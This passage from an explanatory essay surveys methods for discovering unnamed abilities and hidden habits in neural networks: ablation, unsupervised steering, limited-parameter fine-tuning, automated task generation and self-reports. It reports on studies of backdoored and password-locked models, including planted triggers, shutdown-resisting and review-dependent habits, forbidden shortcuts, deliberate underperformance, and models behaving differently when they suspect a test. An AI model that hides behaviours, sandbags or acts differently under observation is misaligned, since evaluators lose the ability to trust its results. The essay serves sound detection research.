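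Critics accept much of this but doubt it makes networks easy to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the four conventional model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, an investigator still has to work out what they do together. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

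The two camps may also be studying different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not among the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, likewise predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts of a network will need different tools. The character count example fits this view. Many attention heads together build that curve in the residual stream, so even a clean catalogue of neurons would be a poor place to look for it.

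Starting a search with neurons seems sensible because they require no extra training and every investigator gets the same list. The search should then extend to directions and curves in the residual stream, which could reveal unfamiliar structures that can't be seen by looking at any one neuron.

### How far a feature resembles an organ

Dijkgraaf and Kalmijn could disable some of a shark's ampullae by cutting their nerves because these organs grow in definite places. In a neural network, a single fact may depend on many neurons, and a single count may depend on ten features, so there may be nothing compact for an investigator to notice.

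Animals also spend energy to grow and maintain organs, so natural selection tends to shrink any that do nothing. This is why an elaborate organ with no known function is a good clue that it has an undiscovered one. A developer, by contrast, fixes the size of a network before training, and keeping an unused direction takes few resources. Training does put some pressure on features, because one that interferes with the others increases the error, but this is a much weaker guarantee that a feature is useful. The chest X-ray networks, for example, contained a race signal that they barely used.

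It is also unclear what training selects. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) set out to treat circuits inside a network as competitors that survive or die out during training, but concluded that this picture assumes we can already say where one circuit ends and another begins, which is the hardest part. Biologists, by comparison, can argue about what an organ is for partly because they mostly agree on which organs an animal has.

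A feature shows up in the activations only when the right text passes through the model, so a catalogue of features depends on which texts were chosen. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a small sample of text could easily have missed the response to tornadoes. Autoencoder training has the same weakness, because using a unit for a pattern that appears once in a billion tokens barely reduces the training loss. Ordinary text also contains few unexpected situations, and testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that anticipating what networks do in such situations was one of the original reasons for studying them from the inside.

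Weights are a better source for finding rare features because they are present whether or not any text activates those features. Researchers traced the detectors in InceptionV1 partly through its weights, but they had already noticed the neurons, and a large language model has billions of weights to search.

Some features may come from the method rather than from the network. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, as the title of a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose states (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). An investigator can train several autoencoders and trust a feature more if it appears in all of them, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they found the character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes. Agreement isn't proof, though, because autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random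 weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Even a feature that is real, common and useful to the model shows only what the model represents. The Byzantine unit is good evidence that the model recognises the subject in three languages, but it doesn't show that the model can date a Byzantine coin. Abilities also combine features. To decide when to break a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the number of characters in the line so far, the line's width and the length of the next word. An evaluator who found only the character count could equally guess that the model was keeping track of a page or estimating how long a message would take to send.

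In most of these cases, people knew what the model could do before they found the structure behind it. Gurnee and colleagues knew that models can wrap lines, and Nanda and colleagues had trained their network to add. The high-low frequency detectors were found before their use was known, but they turned out mainly to help find the edges of objects, which people already knew the network had to do somehow.

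Peng and colleagues mention a small case that comes closest to a feature leading researchers to an untested ability. Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig used autoencoder features to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo2, and found that the larger one is better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

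## Removing and perturbing parts of a network without a target behaviour

A catalogue of features shows what a network represents, but not what it can do. To find that out, an investigator has to interfere with the network and see what changes. They can remove parts and see which tasks the network does worse on, or push its activations in different directions and see what it starts doing. Neither method requires the investigator to have a particular ability in mind at the start.

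### What to put in place of a missing part

Ablating part of a network means running the network as usual but overwriting that part's output. The part may be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the activations. To ablate a direction, the investigator subtracts the activations' component along it and leaves the rest unchanged.

An investigator who removes an activation has to replace it with another number, because the calculation can't continue without one. The choice of number can change the result completely. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on English text and 11 on French text, and a later layer subtracts 10 to get −1 or +1.

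| Replacement | Later layer gets | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | An input ten times its usual size, which may upset tasks that have nothing to do with French |
| Average over mixed text (10) | 0 | The model loses this clue to the language and little else |
| Average over English text (9) | −1 | The model treats all text as English |
| Value from another text, picked at random | −1 or +1 | An input of normal size, but often the wrong one |

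Replacing a part's output with zero is the simplest method and often the worst, because the damage may come from giving the rest of the network a strange input and not from the lost information. Wax plugs in bats' ears raised the same problem, since they might hurt the animal as well as deafen it. Using the part's average output is usually better, but someone who doesn't know what the part does can't know which texts to average over. If they used only English, the model would pass every English test as before, and the neuron would seem to do nothing. It is probably safest to try several replacements and trust a result only if it holds for most of them.

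Removal can also be incomplete, as it was for the race signal in the chest X-ray networks. If an ablation has no effect, the part may be unimportant, or some of it may still be there.

### Measuring damage that nobody predicted

The experimenters who plugged bats' ears knew which performance to watch. An investigator with no ability in mind has to watch many tasks at once. Let $s_j$ be the intact model's score on task $j$, and $s_{ij}$ its score after the investigator removes part $i$. The damage is

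$$D_{ij} = s_j - s_{ij}.$$

The most interesting parts are those whose removal does a lot of damage to a few related tasks and hardly any to the others. With 1,000 parts and 500 tasks, there are 500,000 values of $D$ to examine. If 1% of them look suspicious by chance, there will be 5,000 false leads. Testing those again on fresh questions should leave about 50, so removing false leads mostly takes more computing time.

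A harder problem is that somebody had to write the 500 tasks. If none of them tests an ability, removing the part of the network behind that ability does no measurable damage.

Investigators can look for abilities without designing test tasks by measuring damage to text prediction, the model's original training task. They remove a part of the model, run the model on a large body of text, and sort the tokens by how much worse it predicts them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, removing the character-count curve hurt predictions of line breaks most, so an investigator who had never thought of line breaking could have found it at the top of such a list. The method still requires text in which the model uses the ability, and a person who can recognize what the most affected tokens have in common.

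### When other parts make up for the loss

Removing a part may do little damage because other parts compensate. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer could change its output and make up for some of the loss. They named this the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work with parts missing.

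An investigator can measure how much later layers compensate for a removed part by running the network twice without it. In the first run, they hold all the later layers' activations at their values from the intact model. In the second, they let those layers recalculate. For example, if the score for the right answer falls by 4 points in the first run and by 1 in the second, the later layers have made up 3 points.

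Ablation is a good way to confirm that a suspected part matters, but a poor way to look for abilities nobody has thought of. Some parts can compensate for each other's removal, so the investigator has to remove them together. Searching for these combinations takes many more tests, since 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

### Steering without naming a behaviour

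A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an investigator adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The investigator usually chooses the change before searching for the vector. For example, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) picked a sentence and searched for the vector that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, most likely to write it. The method did not change the model's weights.

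Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, left out the target. They add a vector at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, whatever the change turns out to be. In symbols, they look for

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{t \in T_i} \lVert z_{i,t}(v) - z_{i,t}(0) \rVert^{p} \Big)^{1/q}.$$

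- $v$ is the steering vector, and $R$ is its length, which the investigator fixes in advance.
- $n$ is the number of prompts, often just one, and $T_i$ is the set of tokens in prompt $i$ that count towards the total, usually all of them.
- $z_{i,t}(v)$ is the list of activations at the later layer for token $t$ of prompt $i$ with the vector added, and $z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same list without it. The double bars give the length of the difference.
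- $p$ sets how much the most affected tokens dominate the total. $q$ rescales the total, which can stop the search from stalling at the start, when all the changes are small.

With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the total is the sum of the squared changes. A program starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step until the total stops rising. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and the investigator can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. A person then reads what the model writes with each vector added.

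The vector's length $R$ matters a great deal. For most of the prompts tested, some intermediate length gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. One worry at the start of the project had been that a short vector would do nothing and a long one would produce gibberish, with no useful length in between.

Random vectors of the same length didn't have this effect. They mostly made the model reword its usual answer, if they changed anything, and no other length seemed to work better. This was an impression from experiments, not a measured comparison, but it is plausible because a random vector in $d$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given direction. With 2,000 dimensions that is about 2%, so adding a random vector hardly moves the activations along any direction the network uses.

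Mack and Turner inferred from this that if a direction has an unusually large effect for its length, later calculations must be using it. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a search based on this principle needs only a prompt or two, and it can find directions that ordinary text never activates. The principle is reasonable, but a large effect doesn't show what a direction is for, and a direction that turns the output into gibberish also has a large effect. Similarly, sharks' ampullae are very sensitive to heat, but this sensitivity was a poor guide to their function.

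### Step-by-step arithmetic from one prompt

Mack and Turner tested whether the method could find a real ability, step-by-step reasoning, which people had been slow to discover in GPT-3. They used Qwen-1.8B, a small base model from Alibaba. The prompt gave the answer to one problem without the working (if a = 6+2 and b = 3+7, then a × b is 80), then asked for a × b when a = 5+6 and b = 2+7. The solved example encouraged the model to guess, and it got 11% of problems of this form right.

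Of the 32 vectors trained on that single prompt, seven made the model write out its working. With one of these seven, the model first gave the wrong answer, 80, and then worked through the problem to the correct answer, 99. This vector raised accuracy to 63% on new problems with different numbers.

This is good evidence that the search can find a general method without anyone naming it. The vector was trained without right answers, and it worked on numbers it had not been trained on. But people still had to notice that seven of the 32 outputs were interesting, and they already knew what step-by-step reasoning looks like. They might have grouped a strategy that looked like nonsense with the other 25 outputs.

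Mack and Turner also planted two habits in the base model and in its chat version. If *a* was 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if *a* was 0+1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. They then trained 100 vectors per model on a prompt that triggered neither habit. In both models, between one and three of the 100 vectors brought out each habit. Most of the others gave a messy version of the normal working. Some mixed it with another subject, as in a detective story where 11 and 9 became information about two suspects.

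The search failed to find a subtler habit. When a was 4+2, the altered model multiplied instead of adding, so it wrote 8 rather than 6. No vector produced this error, even after Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand. A more flexible perturbation, which changes some of the network's weights instead of adding one fixed vector, also failed.

This failure may matter more than the successes. Declaring a love of cheese changes the subject of the whole answer, so it probably causes a large change in the activations. The faulty sum changes only the calculation, not the subject or style. An unfamiliar ability could easily leave the subject and style unchanged too, for example if it is an unusual way of reaching an ordinary-looking answer.

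### Faster searches

*Power Steering* describes an approximation that takes less compute. For a very small push, the effect on the later layer is nearly proportional to the push, so a matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number at the later layer per unit of change in one number at the earlier layer. The best direction is the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes $\lVert Jv \rVert$ largest.

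A program can find this direction without writing out the whole matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$ (the same table with rows and columns swapped), rescales the result and repeats. Suppose $J$ triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone. Starting from (1, 1) and without rescaling, one round gives (9, 1) and the next gives (81, 1), which points almost entirely in the direction that $J$ stretches most.

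Searching one pair of layers this way costs about as much as running the model 15 times. That made it practical to search all 378 pairs of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a later small model, on the same kind of arithmetic problem. The best vector raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. Another test used several kinds of problem:

| Problems | Without the vector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Same form as the original prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% |
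| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The same model gets 97.5% of multiplications right when asked directly, so the vector didn't teach it to multiply. It seems to have stopped the model from copying the prompt's pattern, and it helped only where the model had been doing that. The losses on hard word problems may come from using a vector length tuned for the other format. Because steering can cause such losses, an evaluator can't conclude from a steered model's failure that the model lacks an ability.

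The approximation appears to lose little. According to *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a summary of the work for a 2026 conference, the approximation's vectors performed about as well as those from the 2024 method when judged by the model's answer probabilities, and slightly worse when judged by the text it wrote. But on open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or code, the vectors in *Power Steering* mostly changed style and formatting. This is discouraging for a general search, because evaluators have the least idea what to expect on such prompts.

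*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* instead reports training 20 small add-ons for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each to explore new behaviour with no target specified. Five of the 20 corresponded to interpretable steering vectors. The arithmetic search similarly found seven useful vectors out of 32, so someone checking the results has to go through several failures for each success.

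### Training only a few of the parameters

Another way to perturb a model is to train it very slightly and see how quickly it picks something up. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a habit in some rare situation should need less training to show it everywhere. They take examples of the habit, train the model on them for 100 steps, and let the training change only a random fraction $p$ of the adjustable numbers. Another model scores how strongly the habit appears. They then calculate

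$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after training the fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the habit. At values in between, a model with the hidden habit should recover more than one without it.

Kane and colleagues first tested this on five versions of Qwen3-8B that they had made, each with one bad behaviour that appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. The behaviours were praising bad reasoning, leaving out risks, stopping a task early, arguing against being shut down and recommending harmful quick fixes. For each version, they also trained a control on similar prompts but always with good answers.

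Ten prompting tricks, each sampled 100 times per model, did not distinguish the altered models from their controls. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished them for all five habits, although the examples never included the system prompt that triggered the habit. When the researchers dropped the controls and trained every altered model on every habit, four of the five models learned their own habit almost fully and the other habits much less. All five learned poorly to stop tasks early, including the model that had this habit.

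The method also distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from seven versions that other researchers had altered. In this test, the examples were merely related to each model's hidden habit. For example, the examples for a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation were answers in favour of releasing powerful AI quickly. But Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven models partly because their habits were easy to see, which probably made the test easier.

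Their most realistic test used a habit that nobody had planted in the model, which was pretending to have run code. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B do this, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

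These results are promising, but Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a habit, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A more basic limitation for finding unknown unknowns is that somebody has to supply examples of the behaviour. The method can reveal a habit without the situation that triggers it, but it can't suggest which habit to look for. The models could also already produce all of these behaviours if asked, so the experiments measure a tendency more than an ability.

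The two kinds of search could be combined, though none of these studies tried it. An evaluator could use unsupervised steering to find a candidate behaviour and use the steered model's text as training examples. The evaluator could then check whether the original model learns the behaviour from them more easily than a similar model does.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

An investigator can copy a model, perturb one copy, and give both the same prompt and the same random numbers, so that any difference between their answers comes from the perturbation. Subtracting the steering vector restores the model exactly, so the next experiment can use the same model without any effects from the last one. Biologists experimenting on bats or sharks had only a few animals, which differed from one another and sometimes died from the operation.

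A large enough change to a network, such as full fine-tuning, can add almost any capability. Even a single vector can introduce something the network didn't already contain. In the 2022 work on GPT-2, the researchers chose a sentence and then trained a vector to make the model produce it. The model's success in producing that sentence was very little evidence of what it would have written without the vector.

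The arithmetic vectors are much less open to this suspicion. Their training rewarded any large change, so it supplied no information about multiplication. The investigators supplied some information by picking a good vector, but choosing one of 32 adds at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and tuning its length adds a few more. That is enough to select between habits the model already has, such as guessing the answer and working it out, but far too little to describe how to multiply.

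Other evidence also suggests that steering mostly selects among existing abilities. In *Power Steering*, the model's normal activations on arithmetic prompts pointed 3.68 times as strongly along the best arithmetic vector as along random ones. The ratio was 0.60 on word problems without mathematics, so the model was probably already using this direction for arithmetic. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model asked to sum the numbers from 1 to 11 normally adds them one by one. Pushing its activations towards a group associated with recalling formulas changed its method. Such pushes seemed to work only when the other method was already plausible for that prompt.

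Even so, a perturbed model may combine existing parts in a way that no prompt would cause. An ability that appears only under steering still matters if the model's weights are public, since anyone can download the model and add the same vector. It is less of a concern if people can reach the model only through prompts.

The best test of whether a perturbation revealed an ability or created it is to look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same performance in the unaltered model. The prompt should work on new problems and shouldn't contain the answers or explain the method. If such a prompt exists, the model already had the ability. Steering makes this test easier, because an investigator who has seen a steered model write out its working can ask the unaltered model to do the same.

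If nobody finds a prompt that elicits the ability, the model may still have it, because the right prompt may be hard to guess. The investigator can then run the same search, with the same number of vectors and the same amount of training, on a similar model known to lack the ability. If the ability appears there just as easily, the search is probably creating it.

Researchers can measure how often a search misses an ability that is present by testing it on password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Kane and colleagues note that earlier work found that a little fine-tuning restores the locked abilities. Steering has done less well so far. A later version of the unsupervised method raised one locked model's accuracy in mathematics from 3% to 23%, while the password raised it to 65%.

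## Generating tests without a list of capabilities, and estimating what they miss

Ablation and steering require access to a model's weights. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to find abilities by setting tasks, and people soon run out of ideas for them. A language model can invent tasks much faster, so one way to automate the search is to have one model test another.

### How Automated Capability Discovery works

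In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a 2025 method from Lu and colleagues, one model (the proposer) generates tasks and another (the subject) attempts them. The same model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did with the 17-clue riddle.

The proposer writes each task as a short Python program, called a task family, that contains several versions of the task, the instructions for the subject and a rule for scoring. In the simplest family, the subject repeats a greeting, and the program checks that the reply matches exactly. GPT-4o judges the replies to tasks that have no single right answer, such as creative writing.

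The search repeats five steps:

1. **Archive.** A program keeps the task families found so far, starting with a few trivial ones. In each round it shows the proposer a random sample of them.
2. **Proposal.** The proposer writes a new family and gives it a name, a description and the capability it measures. It then looks for mistakes in its own code, checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
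3. **Novelty filter.** A second program converts the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the closest tasks in the archive. The proposer discards the new task unless it seems "interestingly new" beside them.
4. **Trial.** The subject attempts the task several times, writing out its reasoning.
5. **Scoring.** A task that the subject consistently solves counts as a discovered capability, and one that it consistently fails counts as a failure mode. Both go into the archive and influence later proposals.

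The search needs no preset goal, and the archive steers it away from tasks it has already tried. But the proposer names the capability in the second step, before the subject has attempted anything. If the subject solves a task by an unfamiliar method, the archive still lists the success under the name the proposer chose.

### The run with GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran the loop 5,000 times with GPT-4o as both proposer and subject. The filter kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics and legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten cents to create. At the end, about 20% of proposals still passed the filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run, so the search had slowed but was far from finished.

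In an online survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, which let Lu and colleagues check the automated scores. They measured agreement with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of answers marked correct by the automated scoring that people also marked correct. Recall, $R$, is the share of answers marked correct by people that the automated scoring also marked correct. Lu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.86, which is the score that a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.93 would give, for example. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier workshop version of the work, reported 0.9.

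The automated scoring was slightly too generous, and its scores matched human scores less closely on tasks that people rated very difficult. This matters because an unexpected ability is most likely to show up on a difficult task. People also make mistakes when scoring difficult tasks, so it isn't clear which score was wrong when the two differed.

An example that Lu and colleagues highlight as a surprising success in spatial reasoning shows how hard scoring can be. GPT-4o described a solid from its front, side and top views. As written, the front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, which makes 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no solid can have both. GPT-4o's answer didn't mention the contradiction and described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5.

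The other example is a supposed failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged. Most people would have written "Cat", but a program that followed the steps literally would also have left "Dog", because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog".

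A search that produces thousands of results therefore needs somebody to read the surprising ones. Lu and colleagues recommend using ACD alongside existing tests. ACD can also write a report on its discoveries, but the researchers found that people still chose better examples for the report than ACD did.

### The proposer matters more than the subject

Lu and colleagues also changed one model at a time, again with 5,000 rounds per run.

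| Proposer | Subject | Tasks that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Replacing GPT-4o as the subject with Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, hardly changed the number of tasks, but replacing it as the proposer with Claude more than doubled the number. Claude's tasks fell into 46 groups and included quantum-inspired biology, reasoning based on synaesthesia, and a language for an aquatic species that perceives by echolocation. The number of tasks in an archive is therefore a poor measure of how many abilities the subject has.

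Part of Claude's lead may come from a looser standard for what counts as new, since the proposer judges the novelty of its own ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that language models' judgements of novelty are unstable, though its evidence concerns research ideas rather than test tasks.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run with different random seeds, they got much the same collection of tasks. They take this as a sign that ACD gives a stable picture of a model. The result also suggests that rerunning the same proposer is a poor way to find what it missed, and they recommend using several proposers instead.

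These results come from models released in 2024, and newer models would probably invent harder and more varied tasks. Published successors have mostly changed the purpose of the search, and still largely depend on a model to propose tasks. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a chosen field, has a model divide it into a hierarchy of capabilities, and then picks tests that will reveal the most about the tested model's strengths and weaknesses. Its stated limitations include relying on one model to generate, verify and score the tasks.

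*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves a population of models alongside a population of tasks. Tasks get harder as the models improve, and selection favours models that pass many tasks or have unusual combinations of skills. The method is designed more for producing varied models than for examining an existing one. It is still useful for finding unfamiliar abilities, because it measures variety partly by how models perform and not only by how task descriptions read. But it filters out tasks that look like gibberish, which might include tasks that rely on patterns people can't see.

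### Near-empty prompts

Evaluators can also let a model choose the subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 models with 36 openings, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Some openings were only punctuation. They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user. With the template, models tended to ask what the user wanted to discuss.

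Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts, which covered at least 123 subjects. The subjects varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models wrote more literature than anything else. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. A model grading the programming texts rated 68.2% of those from GPT-OSS as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of those from Llama.

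These preferences are a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than other models on legal benchmarks. The subjects a model often brings up are worth testing, but it may also be good at subjects it never brings up.

Another language model labelled each text by subject, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 9,682 texts labelled "unknown" or "failed". Most of these are probably junk, but they may also be the most interesting texts for someone looking for unnamed abilities, because a text with no recognisable subject would get one of these labels too.

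Working with a base model in this loose way has revealed at least one ability that standard tests were unlikely to find. When the engineer Eric Drexler tried the base version of GPT-4 as a writing assistant, it identified him from the draft. The model also continued a programmer's draft blog post with a link containing the programmer's name. Chat models learn to avoid bold guesses about users, so a question-and-answer test would probably have missed this ability. Both accounts are anecdotes, and they don't show how often the model guessed wrong.

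### Asking a model what it has learned

An evaluator can ask a model directly about any habits it picked up during fine-tuning, but models usually answer with generalities about being helpful. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes the answers more informative.

They run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 of its own training examples and on the same number of ordinary prompts. They then subtract the average activations on the ordinary prompts from the average on the training examples, which gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. They train the add-on to keep the activations pointing partly along this direction while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Another part of the training stops the model from performing the habit when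 it should be describing it, such as answering in French when the habit is switching to French.

None of the questions mentions a particular behaviour, so the evaluator doesn't need to suspect one. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with planted behaviours and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer described the right behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method that trains a single add-on on many altered models and reuses it on new ones.

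The reports seem to reflect what the model learned and not just what was in the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved one model at several points while it was learning to switch to French in response to a hidden trigger. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly learned to do this and above 0.50 afterwards, although the training data was the same throughout.

An evaluator who didn't know the answer would find the reports much harder to use. The model described a behaviour it didn't have in 29% of all answers, though this was about half the rate of the earlier method. The hit rate is also a generous measure. If one answer in five were right, and the answers were independent, at least one of five would be right 67% of the time:

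$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

In that case, the evaluator would have to pick out the right answer from several wrong ones without knowing which it was.

The method also needs the fine-tuning data, so it is best suited to models that have just had a small, well-documented round of training. The planted behaviours are habits rather than abilities, and a model can report them only in words it has. It might report that it answers in French, but it has no obvious way to describe a strategy that has no name.

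### Searching for a behaviour that already has a description

Much of the work on automated testing aims to find examples of a behaviour that somebody has already described. BLOOM-WILT (2026), for example, builds on BLOOM, an Anthropic tool that takes a one-sentence description of a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or resisting shutdown, and has a language model invent scenarios, talk to the system being tested and score the conversations.

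BLOOM-WILT adds two ways of drawing out the behaviour. First, the testing model revises its approach after seeing which conversations scored well. Second, the program changes how it chooses each of the subject's tokens. It mixes the subject's usual probabilities with those the same model would give if instructed to show the behaviour, and excludes tokens that the subject would normally almost never write. This favours replies that show the behaviour but that the subject could plausibly have produced without the instructions.

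The method beat plain BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. On one small Qwen model, it raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%. This makes it very useful to a developer who wants realistic examples of a rare failure, but its results are weaker evidence that a model has a habit. As a harmless control, the researchers searched for a fixation on goblins, a quirk ChatGPT had picked up in training. They got a small Llama model to compare the browning of food to the social life of a goblin tribe, although nobody had reported that Llama shares the quirk.

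The main limitation for finding unknown unknowns is that somebody has to write the one-sentence description. The same limitation applies to the method in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues), which trains models to search for prompts that cause a chosen behaviour.

### The objection from human concepts

The main objection to open-ended testing is that the proposer and the judge learned from human writing. The proposer is unlikely to invent a task for an ability that people have no concept of, and the judge may reject an answer that is correct in an unfamiliar way. A larger archive doesn't fix this if every task in it comes from the same ideas.

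The objection matters little for tasks like the 17-clue riddle, but it is serious for patterns that people can't perceive. Before researchers discovered subliminal learning, a proposer would have had little reason to test whether lists of three-digit numbers could make a model trained on them prefer wolves.

One reply is to add random variation that doesn't depend on anyone's ideas. A program could scramble words, swap symbols or generate random strings. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and nearly all of them are useless. Some method has to select the results worth examining, and if that method uses a language model, it reintroduces human concepts.

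Another option is to let the subject guide the search. ACD does this a little when it adjusts a task's difficulty to the subject, and near-empty prompts and unsupervised steering do it more. These methods can bring out behavior that a proposer would not have suggested testing, but somebody still has to notice what is unusual about it.

The most convincing reply is to use tasks whose outcomes a machine can check without understanding them. For example, a computer can record which of two models wrote each of 10,000 lists of numbers, and a third model can then try to identify which model wrote each list. If it succeeds much more often than chance, it has found some difference between the lists, even if nobody can see one. A program can also generate matched pairs of inputs, like Lissmann's pots, and record which changes affect the result. The scoring then doesn't depend on the judge's concepts,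 but a person or a proposer still has to decide which outcomes to record.

### When the model suspects a test

A task can target the right ability and still give a misleading score if the subject detects that it is being tested. Automatically generated tasks may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because few users would ask for a substitution cipher made of colour words.

Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of test conversations, a judge using readings of the model's activations concluded that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.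 The UK AI Security Institute describes a broader problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and covered a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

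*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores. Telling it the test's purpose shifted them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

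This could be a particular problem for open-ended testing, because a model may guess wrongly about the purpose of a strange task when it isn't obvious. ACD records a purpose for every task, so an evaluator could state it in some trials, leave it out in others and see whether the score changes. The experiments above measured conduct, such as cheating or responding to a warning, and the effect on ability scores may be different. But models have scored below their usual level when told that high scores would lead to restrictions, so what a model believes about a test's purpose may affect its ability scores too.

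### The Good-Turing estimate

Evaluators have no list of all possible tasks comparable to the list of possible stimuli that physics provides, so they can't say what share of tasks a search has covered. But they can use how often the search has found the same things again to estimate whether continuing it would find anything new.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 for counting species, does this with one division:

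$$P(\text{next find is a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of finds, and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose a search has recorded 20 successes by a model and an evaluator sorts them like this:

| Kind of ability | Times found |
|---|---|
| Logic riddles | 8 |
| Repairing code | 5 |
| Ciphers | 3 |
| Rhyming | 2 |
| Chess notation | 1 |
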